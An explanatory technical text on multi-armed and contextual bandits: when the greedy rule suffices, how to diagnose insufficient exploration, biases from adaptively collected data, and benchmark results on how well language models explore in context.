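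For two actions and β = 0, their approximation to the chance of this is

½ × e^(−2αΔ / (p(1 − p)))

where p is the better action's success rate and Δ is the gap. With rates of 0.5 and 0.6, this is about 0.15 per cent. Over 10,000 patients, settling on the worse treatment then adds about 1.5 lost recoveries on average, and the early trials add about 7. The total of 8.5 is well below the 72 estimated for UCB1, although this choice of α relies on knowing the gap.

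With ten million patients, the same small chance of failure would mean almost 1,500 fewer recoveries. A larger α prevents this, and the α needed grows only logarithmically with the horizon. Zhou and colleagues also give versions that don't require knowing the horizon or the success rates. In their simulations, the tuned rules matched or beat Thompson sampling and information-directed sampling.

### How varied cases can do the exploring

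In a contextual problem, the greedy rule may give patients different treatments because their predicted responses differ. The learner then collects data on several treatments without giving any patient a treatment that looks worse for them.

Bastani and colleagues prove that this can be enough for two treatments with linear rewards. Each patient has a list of features X, and each treatment has its own unknown weights. If u is the difference between the two sets of estimated weights, the greedy rule gives the first treatment to patients with X·u > 0 and the second to those with X·u < 0. Their condition, covariate diversity, is that for every possible u,

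smallest eigenvalue of E[ XXᵀ × 1(X·u ≥ 0) ] ≥ λ

for some fixed λ above zero. The indicator 1(X·u ≥ 0) is 1 for patients on one side of the dividing line and 0 for the rest. The condition means that however the doctor divides her patients this way, each side still contains enough variety to estimate every weight. Both treatments therefore keep producing useful data, even if her current estimates are badly wrong.

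For example, suppose two independent features are each spread evenly between −1 and 1. By symmetry, the matrix is half of E[XXᵀ] for any u other than zero. Since the average square of each feature is 1/3, the smallest eigenvalue is 1/6 and the condition holds. If few patients are close to the dividing line between the treatments, regret then grows only as ln T, the best possible rate.

Covariate diversity fails if one of the features is a constant, and a model needs a constant when one treatment may be better for everybody. The doctor can then come to believe that a treatment is worse for every patient and stop using it, as in the ordinary bandit problem. With more than two treatments, or without covariate diversity, Bastani and colleagues prove only that the greedy rule succeeds with some probability.

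They therefore propose Greedy-First, which starts with the greedy rule and repeatedly tests whether each action's data are varied enough for its estimates to converge fast enough. If the test fails, Greedy-First switches permanently to a method that explores. Its regret grows at the best rate even without covariate diversity, and when covariate diversity holds, it will probably never need to explore.

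Kannan and colleagues let an adversary choose d features for each action, then add random noise with standard deviation σ to each feature. If all actions share the same weights, each result improves the estimates for every action, so the greedy rule needs no initial data. Its regret is at most of order √(dT)/σ², ignoring logarithms. If each action has its own weights, the learner needs some initial data on every action, because noise can't improve the estimates for an action that the learner never takes. The amount needed doesn't depend on the horizon T, but with too little, regret can be proportional to T.

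These bounds are weak when there is little noise. With five features and σ = 0.1, √(dT)/σ² is larger than T until about round 50,000.

Variety helps because it can rule out decoys. In a linear problem with shared weights, if each action's features vary independently in every direction, the mean rewards from any policy determine all the weights, so no decoy can match those rewards. Slivkins and colleagues note that even tiny variations are enough, although learning may be slow. Variety among customers is not enough, however, if only one product in a shop has a certain feature and the shop wrongly believes that customers dislike that feature. The greedy rule never offers that product, and sales of the others provide no information about the feature.

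Varied contexts also help much less when the learner knows only that similar patients respond similarly to similar treatments. A result then provides little information about very different cases, so a decoy can match the truth in every case the learner tries and differ in others. Slivkins and colleagues conclude that the greedy rule seems to need both varied contexts and a model with a fixed set of parameters, so that data from some cases determine the predictions for all the others.

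### A test on more than 500 datasets

*A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, 2018) tested the greedy rule on supervised datasets, treating each label as an action and showing the learner only the outcome of the action it chose. The final version (2021) uses 516 datasets from fields such as medicine and text classification, with one correct label per example, plus five datasets with several correct labels and three with graded losses.

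All the methods used linear models, which they updated after each example. RegCB is an optimistic method similar to LinUCB. Cover-NU trains a set of policies, favoring ones that choose different actions, and explores only among the actions they choose. Another competitor, a version of Thompson sampling, trains several models on randomly reweighted data. The last was epsilon-greedy.

The table gives the number of datasets on which the greedy rule did significantly better, minus the number on which it did significantly worse. The first two columns cover 322 datasets that the researchers used to choose the learning rate but none of the methods' other settings. These two columns differ in whether the program coded right and wrong answers as losses of −1 and 0 or as 0 and 1. The last column covers the 83 of these datasets with at least three actions.

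| Greedy rule against | Losses −1 and 0 | Losses 0 and 1 | Three or more actions, losses −1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegCB | −9 | −62 | −7 |
| Cover-NU | +11 | −17 | −4 |
| Thompson sampling (approximate) | +48 | +38 | +20 |
| Epsilon-greedy | +53 | +51 | +18 |

With losses of −1 and 0, the greedy rule came a close second to RegCB. Bietti and colleagues suggest that variety in the contexts provided some exploration, and that random tie-breaking and noise from the updates may have helped. The coding of losses affects a model's predictions before it has much data, though in principle it should make no difference. When the researchers tuned every setting separately for each dataset, the greedy rule did worse than every other method except epsilon-greedy, possibly because it had fewer settings to tune.

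Bastani and colleagues cite this benchmark as showing that the greedy rule beat a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 datasets, but the published counts of significant differences support a weaker claim. The rule did best on large datasets with predictable labels. It slightly outperformed every other method on the 13 datasets with at least 10,000 examples and a supervised error of at most 10 per cent.

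Classification is a favourable test for the greedy rule. Bietti and colleagues report that 404 of the 525 single-label datasets in the 2018 version of the benchmark had only two actions. With two labels, exactly one is right, so the two actions' success rates add up to 1 for every type of example. This is the same structure as the known sum of 1.1, but the methods didn't use it directly because they fitted each action separately. If the labels are predictable, a wrong action also fails nearly every time. A doctor whose treatments succeed with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6 can't identify the worse one as easily, because it still works for half her patients.

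The datasets also don't change over time, and every result arrives immediately. A greedy learner might do much worse if an action it had abandoned later improved, but these tests could not detect this.

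## How to check whether a learner explores enough

A doctor who has treated 10,000 patients knows how many recovered, but not how many would have recovered on the best treatment, so she can't calculate her regret. If she settled early on the treatment that succeeds half the time, even though the other is better, her records may show a steady 50 per cent success rate and a few poor results from the other treatment, just as they would if the other treatment were worse. Most checks therefore start with simulated problems, where the designer sets the success rates.

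### Checks in simulation

The first check is to run the learner on problems with known means and measure its regret. The best way to calculate regret is to multiply the number of times the learner takes each action by that action's gap, then add the results. The number of recoveries among 10,000 patients varies by about 50 from luck alone, and this calculation leaves out that noise. The learner's regret can then be compared with that of the greedy rule, UCB1 and Thompson sampling on the same problems. The test should include problems with different gaps, because a rule can do well at one gap and badly at another.

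The test should also include many runs. If a learner settles permanently on the worse treatment in 1 per cent of runs, a test with 20 runs has an 82 per cent chance of missing the problem. When a test of n runs finds no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. This upper limit is 14 per cent for 20 runs and 1 per cent for 300.

Total regret measures how much the learner loses, and the shape of the regret curve shows whether the learner is still learning. If regret doubles when the horizon T doubles, the learner keeps losing at the same rate. If regret rises by about 41 per cent, it is growing as √T, and if each doubling adds the same amount, it is growing as ln T.

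A straight line can come from two opposite faults, though. Suppose one learner locks onto the worse treatment in a fifth of its runs, and another gives the worse treatment to every fifth patient. Both lose 200 recoveries over 10,000 patients on average. The first loses either 1,000 or almost nothing, and the second loses 200 every time. Averaging the runs hides this, but two further statistics from *Can large language models explore in-context?* bring it out:

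- The suffix failure rate is the share of runs in which the learner never takes the best action again after some round, usually the halfway point. A high rate means that the learner gives up on good actions too early.
- The uniformity score is the least-used action's share of the rounds, multiplied by K. It is 1 if the learner uses all actions equally and 0 if it never uses one of them. If the score stays high as the rounds pass, the learner isn't acting on what it has learned.

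| Learner | Average regret | Suffix failures | Uniformity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locks onto the worse treatment in a fifth of runs | 200 | 20% | Near 0 |
| Gives every fifth patient the worse treatment | 200 | 0% | 0.40 |
| UCB1 (earlier estimate) | 72 | Near 0% | 0.14 |

By the same estimate, UCB1's score falls to 0.004 after a million patients, while the second learner's stays at 0.40.

Neither statistic is conclusive. A learner might return to the best action after the test ends, and using it once by accident in the second half is enough to avoid a suffix failure. But reward alone can be more misleading in a short test. In one experiment with 100 rounds, GPT-4 had a higher median reward than UCB, even though it abandoned the best action in half of its ten runs. In the other runs, it settled on the best action almost at once and lost little reward to exploration.

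Single decisions are also a poor measure of whether a learner explores enough, because they depend on how the earlier data was collected. When the researchers gave UCB past results from random choices, it picked the least-used action 46 per cent of the time, compared with only 9 per cent when the past results came from its own choices. A learner therefore has to be tested on whole runs in which it collects its own data.

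### Evaluating a new rule from old records

Simulated patients may differ from real ones. If an existing system has logged its choices, the designer can sometimes estimate how a new rule would have performed without trying it on anyone.

In the contextual example, the first treatment succeeds for 80 per cent of younger patients and 20 per cent of older ones, and the second for 50 and 70 per cent. Suppose doctors have been giving each age group its better treatment 90 per cent of the time and the other treatment in a random 10 per cent of cases. In their records, the first treatment succeeds 74 per cent of the time and the second 68 per cent. Yet if everyone received the first treatment, only half would recover. Its recorded success rate is higher because 90 per cent of the patients who received it were young.

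Importance weighting, which Exp3 also uses, corrects this by dividing each reward by the probability of the logged choice. An older patient who received the first treatment then counts ten times and a younger one 1.1 times, so the estimate for giving everyone the first treatment averages 50 per cent.

This works only if the system recorded the context, the action, the reward and the probability of each choice at the time. The probabilities are hard to reconstruct later because a learner's estimates keep changing. Thompson sampling never calculates them, so the designer has to estimate them by repeating its random draws before each choice. UCB1 and the greedy rule are deterministic apart from ties, so their logs contain only the outcome of the action they picked.

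Rare choices also make the estimate noisy. In this example, the estimate from 10,000 logged patients is as precise as one from a direct trial in which about 2,100 patients all get the first treatment. If the doctors had made exceptions only 1 per cent of the time, it would be as precise as one from a trial of about 250.

If no older patient ever received the first treatment, weighting can't help. The younger half of the patients contributes 40 percentage points to the overall success rate, and the older half could contribute anything from 0 to 50. The overall rate could therefore be anywhere from 40 to 90 per cent, however many patients the log contains. A regression model can predict the missing outcomes, but the log has no data against which to test those predictions.

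A system in use can avoid this by making some of its choices at random. If the doctor in the running example assigns 10 per cent of her 10,000 patients at random, about 50 fewer patients recover, but she gets about 500 results on each treatment. That is enough to measure the difference in success rates with a standard error of about 0.03. If she had abandoned the better treatment, these results would probably show it.

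### Why averages from adaptive data are too low

A learner's own averages are an unreliable measure of how good its actions are. In an earlier example, a doctor tried a new treatment on one patient, and on a second only if the first recovered. The treatment's true success rate was 60 per cent, but its recorded rate averaged 48 per cent.

There is a general formula for this bias. Whatever has happened so far, the next result from an action equals its true mean μ on average. The action's total reward is therefore μ × E[N] on average, where N is its number of trials. If the learner always tries the action at least once, it follows that

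E[average] − μ = −Cov(N, average) / E[N]

Most learners use an action more after good results, so the covariance is positive and the average is too low. In the example, the covariance is 0.192 and the expected number of trials is 1.6, which gives a bias of −0.12. The bias disappears if we pool many runs and divide all the successes by all the trials, because the unlucky runs then count for less, but a real experiment has only one run.

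The bias is usually worst for an action the learner has abandoned, because its few results include the failures that led the learner to stop choosing it. Comparing averages then exaggerates the gap between that action and the others. Ordinary confidence intervals can also be wrong, because they assume that the number of trials doesn't depend on the results. Remedies include using importance weights and using only the results of random choices, since those choices don't depend on earlier results.

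### Patient benefit and statistical power

Villar and colleagues simulated a trial with 148 patients and treatment success rates of 0.3 and 0.5. Assigning patients by the Gittins index led to 11 more recoveries than equal randomisation, but reduced the statistical power from 81 to 36 per cent.

Much of this loss comes from having too few patients on the worse treatment. With 74 patients in each group, the difference in success rates has a standard error of 0.079. With groups of 128 and 20, about the split the Gittins index produces, the standard error is 0.112. By a normal approximation, this increase alone lowers the power from 81 to 56 per cent. The rest probably comes from variation in the split between runs and from the stricter tests that small groups require.

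The number of later patients determines which design helps more people. Suppose the worse treatment is the current standard, and hospitals adopt the new one only after a significant result. Equal randomisation is then 45 percentage points more likely to get the better treatment adopted, which adds an average of 0.09 recoveries per later patient. After about 120 later patients, this gain outweighs the 11 extra recoveries from the Gittins index.

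Tempered Thompson sampling was a better compromise, gaining almost six recoveries over equal randomisation for one percentage point of power.

Adaptive allocation can also bias the comparison between treatments if outcomes change during the trial. Suppose two treatments are equally good, but better general care raises the success rate of both from 40 per cent in the first half to 60 per cent in the second. If the learner gives treatment A to 50 per cent of patients in the first half and 80 per cent in the second, A ends up with an overall success rate of 52 per cent and B with 46 per cent. Comparing the treatments within each half removes this false difference, and equal randomisation throughout would have prevented it.

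### The first systematic tests of language models

Researchers have used the same checks on language models. In a typical test, the prompt describes the actions and lists the results so far, and the model outputs its next choice. The model's weights stay fixed, so it can learn only from the prompt.

Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran the best-known early tests for *Can large language models explore in-context?* in 2024, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Their main problem had five buttons, one of which paid off 60 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent. They varied the prompt in several ways, for instance by hinting that the model should explore, by replacing the raw list of results with each button's average and number of uses, or by asking the model to reason before answering. These are some of the results for GPT-4 over 100 rounds:

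| Learner | Suffix failures | Uniformity score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.03 |
| With summary only | 60% | 0.07 |
| With hint only | 70% | 0.05 |
| With reasoning only | 50% | 0.09 |
| With all three | 30% | 0.09 |
| With all three and a reminder to reason | 0% | 0.33 |
| With all three, giving probabilities instead of one choice | 0% | 0.49 |
| Greedy rule | 48% | 0.05 |
| UCB | 2% | 0.18 |
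| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 |

Each GPT-4 row covers only ten runs, so the differences between 50, 60 and 70 per cent mean little. The version that gave probabilities never abandoned the best button, but it spread its choices too evenly. Only the version with the reminder passed both checks. In a longer test with 40 runs of 200 rounds each, it had suffix failures in 3 per cent of runs, compared with 12 per cent when it was given the raw list instead of the summary.

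### What prompts and summaries change

In *Exploration with Foundation Models*, Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) found that a small change in the prompt's wording clearly lowered regret. Models did better when told to maximise reward by finding out which arm was best than when told to maximise it by pulling the best arm. With the better prompt, GPT-4 was competitive with UCB and Thompson sampling when the gap was at least 0.4, but it struggled at 0.2. All the models they tested were from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 period.

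A summary helps partly because it saves the model from doing arithmetic. Harris and Slivkins (2025) tested this separately in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* by giving models a raw list of results for five actions and asking for the one with the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often got it wrong, while GPT-5-mini was right every time. But when the best action depended on numerical features of each case, a simple linear regression did better than the language models.

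But a model that only ever finds the highest average is following the greedy rule. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-4 and the small model Qwen2.5-7B pass arithmetic questions to one of two helpers, whose success rates were 0.6 and 0.5, as in the running example. Each model saw how often it had used each helper and how well each had done. In 30 runs of 50 rounds, all three models tended to pick one helper within the first few rounds and stay with it, whether or not it was the better one.

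Fifty rounds are too few to identify the better helper reliably. Even after 25 trials of each, the worse one would have the higher average about a quarter of the time. Since a wrong choice alone could be bad luck, the evidence of a fault is how early the models committed to one helper.

### Randomness, training and reasoning

The obvious way to make a language model explore more is to raise its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks each word or part of a word. Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *DORA Explorer*, point out that random wording need not lead to a different action. They ran Llama-3.1 8B for 500 rounds on a problem with a gap of 0.2:

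| Method | Suffix failures | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 or 0.7 | 90% | 90 |
| Temperature 1 | 85% | 87 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 0% | 35 |
| DORA | 0% | 29 |
| Thompson sampling | 0% | 26 |
| UCB | 1% | 18 |

DORA prompts the model for several different actions at once, scores each by how likely the model was to produce it, and draws one at random. The draws become less random as the run goes on. A very high temperature also prevented suffix failures, but it produced more invalid answers and kept the model from using the best action consistently.

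Training can raise a model's reward without teaching it to keep exploring. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 models on bandit problems, some on worked examples of UCB's calculations and others by reinforcement learning. Over 300 rounds with five actions, the untrained 7B model took the best action 63 per cent of the time. The figure was 81 per cent for the model trained on examples and 86 per cent for one rewarded for matching UCB's choices. UCB itself took the best action 81 per cent of the time.

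In 6 of 64 runs, the model rewarded for matching UCB never chose the best action during the second half. This happened in three runs with UCB itself and in none with the untrained model, so the trained model isn't clearly worse than UCB on this check.

The trained model's written reasoning suggests a cause. The model usually replaced ln t in UCB's bonus with ln(N + 1), so an action's bonus no longer grew while the action went unused. For an action with three trials, the learned bonus stays at 0.34, while UCB's reaches 0.69 by round 300. Like the greedy rule, the learned formula can lead the model to stop choosing an action permanently.

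Longer reasoning seems to help models use evidence more than it helps them collect it. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to find which of four buttons showed red 90 per cent of the time, when the other three showed it 50 per cent of the time. Players could press buttons 2 to 15 times before answering and were scored only on the answer. An ideal player would be right 67.8 per cent of the time. People were right about 61 per cent of the time, and the best models did about as well.

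Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced the loss from misreading the evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but it reduced the loss from pressing uninformative buttons by only 3.0 points. Some models matched or beat people at drawing conclusions, but every model was worse than people at choosing which buttons to press.

### How the names of actions bias exploration

UCB1 ignores the names of actions, but a language model may use them as evidence. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three models a choice of three actions with rewards of 75, 50 and 25. In the main comparison the rewards had no noise, so trying each action once was enough to find the best. The names were either random strings or meaningful labels, which could be helpful or misleading. For example, "Highest" could be the name of the best action or the worst.

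The table shows regret as a share of the largest possible loss when the task was to recommend clothes:

| Model | Random names | Rank names, helpful | Rank names, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| UCB1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

OLMo chose the worst action every time when the names were misleading. Gemini was much less sensitive to rank names, but its regret rose to 0.56 with misleading labels that relied on general knowledge about clothes.

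The names act like a prior. A good prior saves the model from trying poor actions, but a bad one can keep it from ever trying the best action. Warning the models that names might mislead them, and telling them to explore, made them try more actions. This usually lowered regret when the names were misleading and raised it when they were helpful, but the size of the effect varied a lot, and each condition had only ten runs.

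Exploration also depended on the sign of the rewards. The models explored much more when rewards were negative, even though subtracting 100 from every reward doesn't change the gaps between them. Austin and colleagues suggest that the models associate good results with positive numbers.

### Tests of newer models

The most recent test, from October 2026, includes GPT-6.1 Sol and found faults in both directions. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, simulated a laboratory with 160,000 possible candidates and a budget of 60 noisy measurements. Each measurement could go to a new candidate or repeat an earlier one. Only the candidate the model recommended at the end counted, so the test measures simple regret. The landscapes included an artificial one and one based on real data for a protein called GB1. The best candidate in each was worth 8.76:

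| Learner | Repeats, artificial | Final pick, artificial | Repeats, GB1 | Final pick, GB1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Simple scripted rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

The scripted rule tries small changes to its best candidate so far. The researchers tuned the rule's number of repeats after the runs, an advantage the models didn't have. GPT-6.1 Sol did slightly better than the rule on GB1, though the lead is uncertain.

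The first three models in the table repeated measurements too often. On GB1, DeepSeek V3.1 tested an average of 2.4 different candidates. Giving these models a summary of their results on the artificial landscape changed their share of repeats by at most five percentage points, so keeping track of results was not their main difficulty. Giving them a list of untried candidates worked better, because they had been running out of new ones to suggest. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated measurements too rarely. It explored about as well as the scripted rule on the artificial landscape, but often recommended a candidate it had measured only once.

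Other tests also give mixed results. *Failing to Explore* (2026) reports that simple explore-then-exploit programs beat the models on every task and budget tested. In a search for the highest point of a curve, models often settled near a local peak. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), models explored text-based environments without being given a task. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 89.5 per cent of the checkpoints on average, and GPT-4.1 reached 49.3 per cent. Exploring first raised their success on later tasks by 8.6 and 2.0 percentage points respectively. But these environments reward finding new things, and a model can do that well without knowing how often to retry an action whose results are noisy.

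Designers can also leave exploration to a bandit algorithm and use the language model for other parts of the task. Choi and colleagues used a version of LinUCB to decide which other model each model should consult, which improved results. When they gave the models the same information and asked them to balance exploration and exploitation themselves, the models often did worse than random choice.

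Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need LLMs?*, had a language model predict each action's reward several times and used the spread of its answers as the uncertainty in an upper confidence bound. On simulated film recommendations, a version of this method had lower regret than LinUCB when the reward depended on the meaning of a text (35.6 against 43.2), but LinUCB did best when the reward was a linear function of numbers. On tests of sorting short texts into categories, ordinary bandit algorithms that received the texts as lists of numbers matched or beat the language models with a fraction of the computation.
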